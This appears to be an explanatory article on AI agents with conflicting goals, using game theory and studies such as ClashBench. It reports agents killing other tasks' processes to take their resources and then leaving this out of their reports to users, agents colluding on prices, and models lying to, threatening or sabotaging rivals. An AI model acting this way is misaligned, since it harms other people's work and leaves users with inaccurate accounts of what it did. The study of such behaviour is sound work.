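# AI Systems with Competing Aims and How One Can Disadvantage Another

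## AI systems with different aims: the basic ideas

AI systems increasingly work alongside others with different aims, on a shared computer, in a market, or in another environment that several systems can change. When their aims conflict, one system may gain by harming another, for example by stopping its work, taking a resource it needs, or removing information it relies on. Most of the terms used to describe these conflicts come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

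In an invented example, a retailer hires two software firms to modernise the same online shop. Each firm puts an AI agent on the retailer's server with full administrator rights. One agent is told to rewrite the shop's back end in the programming language Go, and the other to rewrite it in Rust. The shop can run only one back end, so at most one agent can finish. Neither firm wishes the other any harm, and neither agent's instructions mention a competitor. Still, each agent's work will be replaced whenever the other installs its own version, and each can lock the other out. The example closely resembles an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which three copies of one model sabotaged one another. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

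A system's objective is whatever it is trying to achieve, whether that aim comes from its instructions, its training or its owner. Two systems are rivals if no outcome fully satisfies both of their objectives. Rivals in this sense need not be hostile, and the two agents on the retailer's server are rivals even before either notices the other.

### Where different objectives come from

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. By this definition, a program that takes a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and edits again is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question is not. Self-driving cars and chess engines also run such loops, and most of the theory applies to them too.

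The simplest reason for agents to have different aims is that they work for different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word principal for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Two agents can each serve their principal faithfully and still come into conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a test in which 4 to 16 researchers each give an agent a queue of computing jobs. All the jobs share one overnight budget that is too small for them, and each agent starts with only its own user's request. The limited budget creates a conflict that nobody wrote into the instructions.

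Copies of the same model can still have competing aims. Each running copy has its own context (the instructions and history it works from), so Reid and colleagues count each copy as a distinct agent. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that different people may well send copies of the same software to act for them. If one copy gets the Go instruction and another gets the Rust instruction, they are rivals even though their code is identical.

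Training is a less visible source of different aims. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects different training regimes to push agents in different directions. Agents that learn as helpers under a coordinating agent may defer too readily to a group. Agents rewarded according to how much each contributed have reason to exaggerate their own share and hide their methods from the others. Competitive tasks may teach agents to exploit opponents. Much of this is forecast, since the AI companies have published little about how they train agents together. The one firmer piece of evidence comes from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest in which, Anderson reports, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened competitors. This behaviour reportedly disappeared when Anthropic removed two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make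 the model resistant to adversarial agents.

### Where these systems already meet

Reid and colleagues talked to companies in 2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. The agents still interact, because assistants working for different people open the same documents, calendars and codebases. These accidental interactions are arguably worse than planned ones, because nobody has written rules for them.

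New products are making such meetings between AI systems routine. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (November 2026) list a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group food order, and Slack channels where agents from different companies work alongside a whole team. They also cite a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would write at least 20% of daily code changes on GitHub, the code-hosting site, by the end of 2026. These meetings began earlier in markets, where adaptive pricing software spread through German petrol stations from 2017. Hammond and colleagues note that groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

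### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006), game theory studies how rational players' choices combine into outcomes that none of them may have intended. In an invented example, two delivery firms, A and B, each let an AI system choose the road for the morning van. Both systems consult a live traffic feed. On a clear day the river road is faster than the hill road, and either road slows down when both vans use it.

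A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a player's objective. Here it is the number of parcels a firm delivers by noon:

| | B takes the river road | B takes the hill road |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the river road | A 5, B 5 | A 8, B 6 |
| A takes the hill road | A 6, B 8 | A 3, B 3 |

A language model need not contain such a table. An analyst uses the numbers to record which outcomes better fit the system's objective.

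A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any alternative, given what everyone else is doing. He and Cevher (2023) state this definition as an inequality between payoffs in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*. If B takes the river road, A's best response is the hill road, which brings 6 parcels instead of 5. If B takes the hill road, A's best response is the river road, which brings 8 parcels instead of 3.

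A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. The delivery game has two obvious equilibria, one in which A takes the river road and B takes the hill road, and one in which they swap. In a third, each system chooses at random, with a five-in-six chance of taking the river road. Against such an opponent, both roads bring 5.5 parcels on average, so neither system has a reason to change. Game theorists call a random choice with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Saylor Academy's *Tackling Multi-person Games* places this result alongside early Cold War research on nuclear strategy.

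This is a general-sum game, meaning that the two sides can gain or lose together, and one can also gain at the other's expense. Both do better if they take different routes than if they share the river road, and they disagree only over who gets the faster route.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. He and Cevher write this as r₁(a₁, a₂) = −r₂(a₁, a₂), so whatever the two players do, player 1's payoff is the negative of player 2's. The delivery game becomes zero-sum if each firm tells its system to care only about its lead, meaning its own parcels minus the competitor's. Now A gets +2 when it alone takes the river road, −2 when B alone takes it, and 0 when both choose the same road. The river road is each firm's best response to anything the other does, so both vans take it. Together they deliver 10 parcels, although they could have delivered 14 by splitting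 up, and neither payoff measures this loss. The roads are the same as before, but under the new objective a parcel that the rival fails to deliver is worth as much as an extra parcel of one's own.

General-sum games can also end badly for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs Conitzer and Oesterheld use, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is a dominant strategy because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each instead of 3.

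The other example is more unsettling because the players want almost the same thing. Two AI agents provide a service together, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower level, and both agents receive that number as payoff. The agent that chose the lower level also gets a bonus of 4, which the two split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other agent then does better by choosing 5 than by matching at 6. This continues down to 0 because undercutting by one level always gives one point more than a tie. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2 and makes the service worthless. Giving agents nearly the same goal therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

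### What an agent consults before it acts

The tables above assume that the players know the payoffs. Real agents have to find out, and that is the job of the observing step in their loop. An information source is anything a system consults before acting. Agents depend on several kinds:

- Files, including an agent's own notes. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes agents on one codebase that claim a task by writing a small text file, which stops the others from starting the same task.
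- Logs and status records, from which an agent learns what has happened on a machine and which programs are running.
- Data feeds and sensors, such as the traffic feeds of the two delivery firms.
- Reports from other agents. In one of Anthropic's tests an agent had to choose between routes it could not see, and all it knew about them came from four "scout" agents, one of which sometimes lied.
- People. In the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulate, the facts that make a patient's case urgent may arrive over two to five separate phone calls, and some come from relatives.
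- Feedback signals, which show an agent how well it is doing: test results while it works, and rewards while it is in training.

Many of these sources are in the same environment as the agents that use them, where a rival with enough permissions can reach them. A system cuts off a rival when it removes or degrades one of the rival's information sources, for example by deleting a log, blocking a feed, or filling a message channel with junk.

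### Conflict, and two other ways for agents to fail together

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI systems by the systems' objectives and by whether the systems are meant to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among systems with the same objective. The researchers demonstrated it with two language models choosing how a car should make way for an emergency vehicle. They had trained one model on American rules (move right) and the other on Indian rules (move left). The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

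Collusion is cooperation that the people affected don't want. Anthropic set up a simulated market with three to eight agents as competing sellers and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. When every direct channel was closed, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap, and it includes harm between rivals. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but they warn that more capable systems could make conflict worse.

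Their definition of conflict doesn't perfectly fit attacks on rivals. It covers any outcome in a general-sum setting where one party could be made better off without making another worse off, so an outcome can harm one party and still fall outside it. Suppose one system cripples another and comes out ahead, and every alternative would have left the attacker with less. That outcome is efficient, so the definition doesn't count it as conflict. The definition also excludes zero-sum games, because no outcome there is better than another for both sides. An analysis of attacks on rivals has to consider both cases.

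### Harm as a side effect, as a means and as an end

When one system harms another, the harm can relate to the first system's objective in three ways. Suppose delivery system A wipes the server log that supplies B's traffic feed, so B's van drives into a jam.

If A wiped the log to free up disk space, the harm to B is a side effect, because A gains the space whether or not B suffers. This kind of harm can also happen when the parties aren't in conflict. For example, a company might drop a column from a data file it shares and never find out that another company's agent has lost a figure it relied on.

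If A wiped the log so that B would pick the wrong road and leave the fast one free, harming B is a means to A's goal. A's gain depends on B's mistake, so if B finds another feed, A loses that gain and has a reason to interfere with that feed too.

If A's objective rewards B's lateness, delaying B is an end in itself for A. Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness as a disposition AI systems might pick up from human-written data or training. But A can have such an objective without malice, because an instruction to maximise its firm's lead over the other firm makes the rival's losses part of the objective.

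Taking a resource by force falls between harming another system as a side effect and harming it as a means. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that needed a resource another task was already using. They use the term "destructive resource preemption" for getting the resource by stopping or damaging that task. An agent that blinds a rival to beat it needs the rival to stay blind, whereas an agent that shuts down someone's program to free a graphics processor only needs the program off that processor and would lose nothing if the program restarted on another machine.

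These ideas don't require a view about whether machines have intentions in the human sense. They depend on how an agent's act connects to its objective, which researchers can often tell from the agent's recorded steps. Xie and colleagues use automatic checks to score whether the other task broke. Separately, a second AI model reads the full record to judge whether the agent deliberately acted against the resource that task was holding.

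The distinction also affects which remedy works. A larger disk resolves a conflict over space, but it doesn't help when one system benefits from its rival's ignorance. A system rewarded for its rival's losses would still have an incentive to cause them even if both systems had everything else they needed.

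## Why one AI system would harm another

An AI system with an ordinary objective can benefit from damaging another system's work. This happens when only one of the two can succeed, when both need the same scarce resource, when a system's reward depends on its rank, or when it expects the other to interfere. One pair of agents can be in all four situations at once. None of these situations requires a hostile instruction, but in each, harming the other system is beneficial only if a particular condition holds, and that condition is sometimes narrower than it first appears.

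### Only one can succeed

Two objectives exclude each other if achieving one makes the other impossible. The agents with the Go and Rust instructions are in this position, as was an agent in the ClashBench tests. Xie and colleagues asked this agent, built on Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max, to book a room for eight people and invite some clients. The only suitable room was already booked for a recurring team meeting. The agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room, sent the invitations and reported success without mentioning the cancellation.

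Exclusion gives one agent a reason to harm another only if the result can still change. If installing the Rust version settled the matter for good, the Rust agent would have no reason to interfere with the Go agent afterwards. It gains from locking the Go agent out only because the Go agent could otherwise reinstall its own version. Likewise, an agent that has already lost has a reason to attack only if it can still reverse the result.

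Two AI systems' aims can be incompatible because of a practical limit, such as when a shop can run only one back end, or only because of how an instruction is worded. For example, an agent told to book a particular room at ten o'clock has to displace the team that has it at that time. If the agent were told only to get its clients into a meeting that morning, it might find the room free at eleven and have no conflict with the team.

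The rules of some games allow only one side to win. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes work by Xu and colleagues on Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers. The language-model agents claimed false identities and made up stories to get their rivals eliminated. Since Werewolf rewards this kind of deception, the result is better evidence that the agents can deceive rivals than that they tend to.

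### Both need the same resource

Two AI systems with unrelated goals can each benefit from stopping the other's work if together they need more of a resource than is available. Suppose one agent forecasts wheat harvests, another transcribes court hearings, and they share a graphics processor that can't handle both jobs. Neither goal requires the other agent to fail, but each agent would have more processor time if the other's job stopped.

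An argument called instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect many clashes between AI systems. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power, time and freedom of action, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. When the supply is limited, what one system acquires is unavailable to others.

This leads to harm only if two more conditions hold, and statements of the argument can treat them too briefly. Taking the resource from another system has to be easier than waiting for it or finding it elsewhere, and the system taking it must not expect a penalty that outweighs the gain. If a spare processor is available nearby, instrumental convergence gives the wheat agent a reason to use it but no reason to stop the transcription.

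Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave an early demonstration of how scarcity leads to attacks. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, they trained pairs of agents by trial and error on a game called Gathering. An agent earned 1 point for each apple it picked up, and the apple grew back after a set delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily removed the other agent from the game. Hitting the other agent earned no points, so the only benefit was having the apples to oneself.

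After 40 million steps of training, agents often fired at their rivals if apples grew back slowly or if a hit kept the rival out for a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful. Agents that gave more weight to future reward were more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents didn't learn to attack.

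Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so the smaller agents probably attacked less partly because they lacked the skill. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses the same game, with language models writing the players' strategies. An attacker can still monopolise the apples, but fighting wastes time and lowers the total harvest.

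### Measuring the conflict between unrelated goals

Gathering is one game in which both agents want apples. A more general test would give two agents unrelated goals and check whether each tends to be better off when the other has fewer options. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tried this in *Instrumental convergence*, part of a series of online posts, using small grid worlds where an agent moves from cell to cell and each position brings some reward.

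They started from a measure by Alex Turner and colleagues, which they write in capitals as POWER. An agent has high POWER in a situation if, starting from there, it could do well at many different goals. For a situation s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and the average is taken over many randomly drawn reward functions. V(s) is the total reward that an agent pursuing R can expect from situation s onwards if it acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward the agent gets just for starting in s, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit.

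For a very short-sighted agent, the formula reduces to the best reward it can reach in one step. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end of a maze can stay or step back, so it gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. At a junction with three exits, it can stay or take any exit, so it gets the best of four, which averages 4/5. For a far-sighted agent, the centre of the maze matters more than the nearest junction, because every goal is within reach from there.

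In the two-agent version, one agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best behaviour for each of many random goals while the other agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze that behaviour, and the AI agent learns its best response to it, again for many goals. Finally, the experimenters compute both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and correlate the two sets of values. The correlation is 1 if the same positions suit both agents and negative if positions that suit one tend to be bad for the other.

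When the two agents always had the same goal, the correlation was exactly 1. With independently drawn goals, it fell to about −0.5 on a three-by-three grid. In a maze of 31 cells, it was −0.54 for short-sighted agents and −0.32 for far-sighted ones. The researchers call this opposition between agents with independent goals "instrumental misalignment-by-default". On the small grid, it disappeared only when the goals correlated at about 0.2, though that threshold depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and unrelated goals.

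Up to this point the agents could pass through each other. When Harris and simonsdsuo stopped them from occupying the same cell, the far-sighted AI agent had its highest POWER in positions from which it could shut the human agent into a dead-end corridor, and the correlation dropped from −0.32 to −0.45. Signs of this appeared quite abruptly once the discount factor passed about 0.9. Harris explained to a commenter that the AI agent would give up its own freedom if it actually blocked the corridor, because it would have to stand at the entrance. Being able to block the corridor was enough to raise its POWER. The same rule slightly reduced the opposition between short-sighted agents, to a correlation of −0.45, because both lose options when they stand side by side.

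This evidence supports instrumental convergence less strongly than the result's name suggests. POWER measures how good a position is, and no agent in these experiments attacked anyone. The human agent can't adapt to the AI agent, which is a severe handicap. The rewards also depend on where both agents stand, so each move by the AI agent changes the rewards that the human agent can reach, even in the mazes where they pass through each other. This is a reasonable model of two systems changing one world, but it includes no scarce good that both want.

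The model also barely covers imperfect information. The AI agent learns with full knowledge of how the human agent will act, and the human agent learned its behaviour before the AI agent was there. Real agents are usually unsure of each other. Two that want the same house built might still fight over the tools, because neither can tell whether the other would do the job properly. Harris describes the findings as existence proofs that rest on "anecdotal examples", which seems right. They show that unrelated goals can put two agents at odds, but it would take tests on real systems to learn how often this happens in practice.

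### What agents do when another task is in the way

ClashBench is such a test, with current language models. Each of its cases has an incumbent task A, which is already running and doing useful work, and a requested task B, which a user now gives to the agent. Both need a resource R. If R has a limited capacity, there is a conflict when

C_A + C_B > C_R

that is, when the capacity A occupies plus the capacity B requires exceeds the total. A conflict also exists if sharing would slow B below what its task requires. For things without a meaningful amount, such as a lock on a file, the two claims conflict if they can't both hold at once.

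Xie and colleagues ran the programs to check that each conflict was real. B had to succeed when the resource was free, fail or slow down while a healthy A held it, and succeed again after A released it. The agent had enough privileges to inspect, change or stop A. It could see the user's request and the files it needed, but not the scripts that created the conflict or graded the agent.

The study used 268 cases covering 55 types of resource. In 248 cases, the resources are computer resources such as ports, memory and disk space, and in the other 20 they are everyday things such as calendars, rooms and travel plans. The study ran 17 models in three agent programs, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, for a total of 30 combinations of model and program.

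In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished B while A ended up broken, which the researchers count as successful preemption. In 57.1% of runs, the agent interfered deliberately, meaning it knowingly acted against the resource A was holding. This figure is higher mainly because some attempts left A intact or did not finish B. Successful preemption occurred at least once in 203 of the 268 cases, including 16 of the 20 everyday ones.

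The type of conflict made a large difference:

| Type of conflict | What it means | Deliberate interference | Successful preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision | both tasks need the same port, path or room | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Passive overwrite | either task can replace a shared state without an error | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lease or lock | A holds an explicit claim, such as a file lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
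| Quota exhaustion | too little of a fixed pool remains for B | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Elastic capacity | sharing slows the work down | 27.3% | 13.9% |

The low figures in the last row make sense if agents mostly interfere to get past an obstacle, because a slow task can still make progress, unlike one that can't get its port.

Interference rates varied widely by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, had the lowest rates of any combination of model and agent program. It deliberately interfered in 31.6% of its runs and broke the other task (successful preemption) in 25.2%. Qwen3.8-Max, also in Claude Code, had the highest, at 70.2% and 61.2%. The agent program also mattered. When the same model faced the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, it deliberately interfered in one run but not the other 17.9% of the time.

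Xie and colleagues then repeated the tests with one of two extra instructions. One told the agent that its container (the isolated environment it was working in) was shared, and asked it to avoid affecting existing processes. This cut deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points, to 49.9%, and successful preemption by 5.9 points, to 38.2%. The other gave the agent authority to kill or stop local processes if the task required it, which raised interference by 7.7 points and preemption by 6.1. Each instruction changed the behaviour only a little, so firmer protection has to come from limiting permissions and isolating tasks.

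These numbers come from a stress test and don't estimate how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. Every case contains a conflict, all cases run on a single machine, and most combinations of case and instruction had only one run per model and program. The AI model that judges deliberate interference can also make mistakes, though 98% of its verdicts were correct in a manual check of 50.

### Careless or hostile?

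These agents may only have been careless. Someone in a hurry who deletes a stray lock file isn't attacking whoever created it, and a program with no information about the other programs around it might break their work without detecting the damage.

The records rule out simple oversight as the main explanation. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs under the default instructions, and they deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those, compared with 36.1% of the runs in which they didn't explicitly recognise it. Some of that gap is expected, since it is hard to target something one hasn't noticed, but if oversight were the cause, recognition should have reduced interference. When agents told the user about the conflict, they interfered before the user had made a decision in 65.6% of runs, and they stopped and left it to the user in only 19.4%.

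The two extra instructions each changed how often agents recognised the conflict by only a little more than one percentage point. They mainly changed what agents chose to do after recognising it.

An agent may notice that a process holds a port without understanding that the process matters to somebody. In ClashBench, an agent's privileges let it stop a process without knowing who owns it, and an agent working alone in a container might well assume that an unfamiliar program was left over from earlier work. Some of the recorded remarks sound as if the agents assumed this. One agent found that another process had locked a code repository, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted the lock, which was in use. But the agents were told that they shared the container and still deliberately interfered in about half of the runs, which weakens this defence considerably.

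Indifference describes the agents' behaviour better than hostility does. They treated the other task as an obstacle whose loss didn't matter to them, which suggests that most of them would have left it alone if a port or processor had been free. One agent, running the model GLM-5.3, paused the other task's workers to free processor time, called this less destructive, and later let them resume. An agent that wanted the other task to fail would have had no reason to do that. Because every ClashBench case involves a conflict, however, the results can't show whether an agent would damage a neighbour's work with nothing to gain.

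Agents sometimes fail to report the harm they cause, and it is hard to tell whether they are hiding it. In 31.9% of the successful preemptions that Xie and colleagues audited for this, the agent's final answer reported success and mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. In one such run, GPT-5.5 was asked to start a training job. It ended a process that was serving a language model from the only available graphics processor, then reported only that training was under way. Xie and colleagues label this "deceptive concealment", though their test only requires an omission. If agents were hiding misdeeds, they should do so more often when instructed to protect other tasks than when permitted to stop them. The rates were similar, at 32.8% and 31.2% respectively, as one would expect if the agents simply leave out whatever the user didn't ask about. Either way, the user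 isn't told, and the owner of the broken task has to discover the problem alone.

### Reward depends on rank

If a system's reward depends on its rank, making a rival worse can increase its reward as much as getting better, as with the delivery systems whose only objective was their lead.

Economists worked this out for employees. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied firms that pay workers according to how they compare with their colleagues. He defined sabotage, as Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, quote him, as any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. Their survey writes the payoff of contestant i as

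πᵢ = w₂ + pᵢ(e, s) × Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

The loser's prize is w₂, and Δw is how much more the winner gets. Contestant i's chance of winning, pᵢ, depends on every contestant's effort e and sabotage s, and cᵢ is the cost to i of its own effort and sabotage. The contestants' chances add up to 1, so anything that lowers a rival's chance raises someone else's.

Suppose two AI agents compete for a contract, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. Both produce 10 units, so each has a 50% chance. Agent A can raise its chance to 60% either by increasing its own output to 15 units or by cutting B's to about 6.7. Both options improve A's chance equally, so A will cut B's output if that takes fewer resources. The choice matters to the customer, because the agents produce 25 units in total in the first case and fewer than 17 in the second.

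Whether sabotage is worth its cost depends on the gap between the prizes. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, raising A's chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 10 to A, so A gains from a sabotage that costs 8. If the winner gets 75 and the loser 25, the same increase is worth only 5, and A does better to leave B alone. This is the idea behind Lazear's main result, that making pay somewhat more equal within a comparison group is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour.

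The incentive to sabotage a rival also depends on the number of contestants. With ten equal contestants, each has a 10% chance of winning, and eliminating one raises the attacker's chance to only 11.1%, because the other eight benefit equally. With only two contestants, eliminating the rival secures the prize. Rank-based sabotage should therefore be most tempting in two-way contests, or where one strong rival is the main obstacle. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that most sabotage targets the most able contestant. They also describe a discouragement effect, in which contestants who expect sabotage put less effort into their own work.

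The evidence about people is mostly consistent with the model, although there are few field studies outside sport because saboteurs rarely keep records. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite many laboratory experiments and a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. They also cite Microsoft, where employees reportedly withheld information from colleagues when the company ranked staff against each other. *Contests and unethical behavior in organizations* (Piest and Schreck, 2020) raises the same concern about business contests in general.

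### Language models in a contest with one winner

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss a task over several rounds, and repeated this with a group of ten. In the competitive version, the instructions described the discussion as a zero-sum game with only one winner and warned that the loser would be removed from the platform, but still told each model that its first priority was the task. The comparison was an ordinary debate without these lines.

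A further model scored every contribution for four behaviours: exaggerating one's own merits, alarmist language, belittling opponents, and flattery. The researchers combined these into a score for what they call over-competition:

| Task (four models) | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
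| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Answer quality also fell under competition. Accuracy on the factual questions dropped from 0.24 to 0.20. Factuality scores, which come from checking the answers' claims against web searches, fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on the research questions and from 0.50 to 0.26 on the essays. In the essay debates, answers drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%. On the research questions, however, the four models' answers drifted slightly less under competition than without it, so this effect is less consistent than the others.

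The fair judge commented on every proposal after each round, using criteria such as correctness and clarity. The comments lowered the over-competition score on all three tasks. They also halved accuracy on the factual questions to 0.10, possibly because they discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

Ma and colleagues mostly measured unpleasant talk, and boasting doesn't damage a rival's work. The closest they came to measuring sabotage was a variant in which the models voted on which proposal was worst. As the rounds passed and the voting eliminated more of them, the models increasingly gave opponents bad reviews to protect themselves. This is sabotage in Lazear's sense, and reviewing was the only way the models could do it. Peer review also reduced over-competition in the debate itself, even though it gave the models a way to hurt rivals.

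The instructions both rank the models and threaten the loser with removal. The experiment has no condition that separates the two, so the increase might come from the threat rather than the ranking. Competitiveness also varied a lot between models and was only weakly related to general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive and ChatGPT-4o the least.

Other experiments suggest that the contest itself matters a good deal. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a bidding arena by Ying and colleagues in which agents competed for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents developed ways of misrepresenting their abilities, without anyone selecting the most deceptive ones, and won more contracts by doing so. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), however, reports that language-model agents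 tend to cooperate rather than settle into Nash equilibria if their prompts cover several rounds and the game isn't zero-sum. The two findings are compatible, since models in the ordinary debate also hardly competed until they were put in an explicit contest.

### Expecting interference

A system may also harm another because it expects to be harmed itself. Leibo and colleagues call this motive fear and distinguish it from greed, the temptation to exploit a peaceful partner. Both motives were present in most versions of Gathering that posed a dilemma. An agent that never fires on an opponent that does is repeatedly removed and never has the apples to itself. If both fire, they keep removing each other, so each at least gets some time alone with the apples.

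One AI system can harm another out of fear, without any greed. Suppose that two agents on a server each choose whether to leave the other alone or lock it out. If both leave each other alone, each gets 4. If only one locks the other out, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If both do it, each gets 1. In this game, called Stag Hunt, neither agent gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, since 3 is less than 4. But an agent that expects to be locked out does better by locking the other out too, since 1 is more than 0.

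Suppose two AI agents can each leave the other alone or try to lock it out. If neither attacks, each gets 4 points. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. An agent that thinks the other will attack with probability p expects 4(1 − p) points from leaving it alone and 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p, from attacking, so attacking is better when p is above one half. This threshold falls as being locked out gets worse for the victim. If the victim loses 4 points instead of getting 0, the threshold is one in six.

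If an agent believes another system may attack and waiting would be costly enough, striking first can become a strategy even when both would have preferred peace. ClashBench offers no evidence on this, because its incumbent tasks are ordinary programs that never strike back. The belief can also be wrong. An agent that finds its files missing may be unable to tell whether a rival attacked it or another system was clearing disk space. If it can't tell, the clean-up raises its estimate of the chance of attack as much as a real attack would.

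## What a system gains by cutting off a rival's information

An agent can disable a rival by stopping its programs, taking its processor or deleting its files. Cutting off the rival's information is less direct, because the rival keeps running but makes worse choices. The attacker gains only if the rival relied on the source and the rival's worse choices happen to benefit the attacker.

### What a source is worth to its user

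The value of information is how much better a decision maker expects to do with a piece of information than without it. For a piece of information X,

value of X = (best expected payoff if the choice can depend on X) − (best expected payoff if it cannot)

Both terms assume that the decision maker makes the best choice it can with the information it has. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, applies the formula to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. With an ordinary weather forecast, the best policy has an expected payoff of 77. Knowing the actual weather would raise it to 91, so perfect information is worth 14, and no improved forecast can be worth more.

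Information never has negative value to a decision maker acting alone, since the decision maker can always ignore it. Its value is zero if the best choice is the same whatever the decision maker learns.

The formula measures value in units of payoff, which can give a different ranking from expected utility when people dislike risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two departments of one organisation. The first can decline a bet or take an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a bet with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For some levels of risk aversion, learning the outcome in advance raises expected utility more in the first department, yet the second should pay more for it. Expected utility and willingness to pay are certain to rank sources alike across departments only if the organisation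 is indifferent to risk. Anyone ranking feeds by the harm from losing them must choose between the same two measures. The examples below assume indifference to risk, so only average payoffs matter.

### The routing example

The routing example is invented, like the earlier delivery game, and has the same two firms and their AI systems, A and B, but different roads. Each morning one of two roads is clear and the other is blocked, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. A system earns 10 if it takes the clear road alone, 6 if both take it, and 0 if it takes the blocked road. Each system has its own traffic feed, which is always right. The two choose at the same moment, so neither can see the other's choice before making its own.

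If B had the roads to itself, its feed would be worth 5, because B would earn 10 every morning with the feed and an average of 5 by guessing. With A also on the roads, the feed is worth only 3. A always takes the clear road, so B earns 6 with its feed and an average of 3 without it.

If A cuts off B's feed and keeps its own, B guesses right on half of the mornings, and each earns 6. On the other half, B drives to the blocked road and earns nothing, while A earns 10.

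| | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both informed | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A has cut off B's feed | 8 | 3 | 11 |

A gains 2 and B loses 3, so the total falls by 1. It falls because B loses 6 each morning that it goes wrong, while A gains only 4.

### Drawing who can see what

With more agents and more feeds, it gets hard to work out by hand who would gain from interfering with what. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, in 2001. It is a graph of a game that shows what each participant can observe, decide and gain. A MAID has three kinds of node: chance nodes for things nobody controls, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes for payoffs. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses solid arrows to show that one thing affects another, and dotted arrows into a decision to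 show what the agent knows when it decides.

The routing example needs these arrows:

| From | To | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which road is clear | A's road | dotted | A's feed works |
| Which road is clear | B's feed | solid | the feed reports on the roads |
| A's decision to cut | B's feed | solid | A can disable the feed |
| A's decision to cut | A's road | dotted | A remembers what it did |
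| B's feed | B's road | dotted | B reads the feed before choosing |
| Which road is clear, A's road, B's road | both payoffs | solid | payoffs depend on all three |

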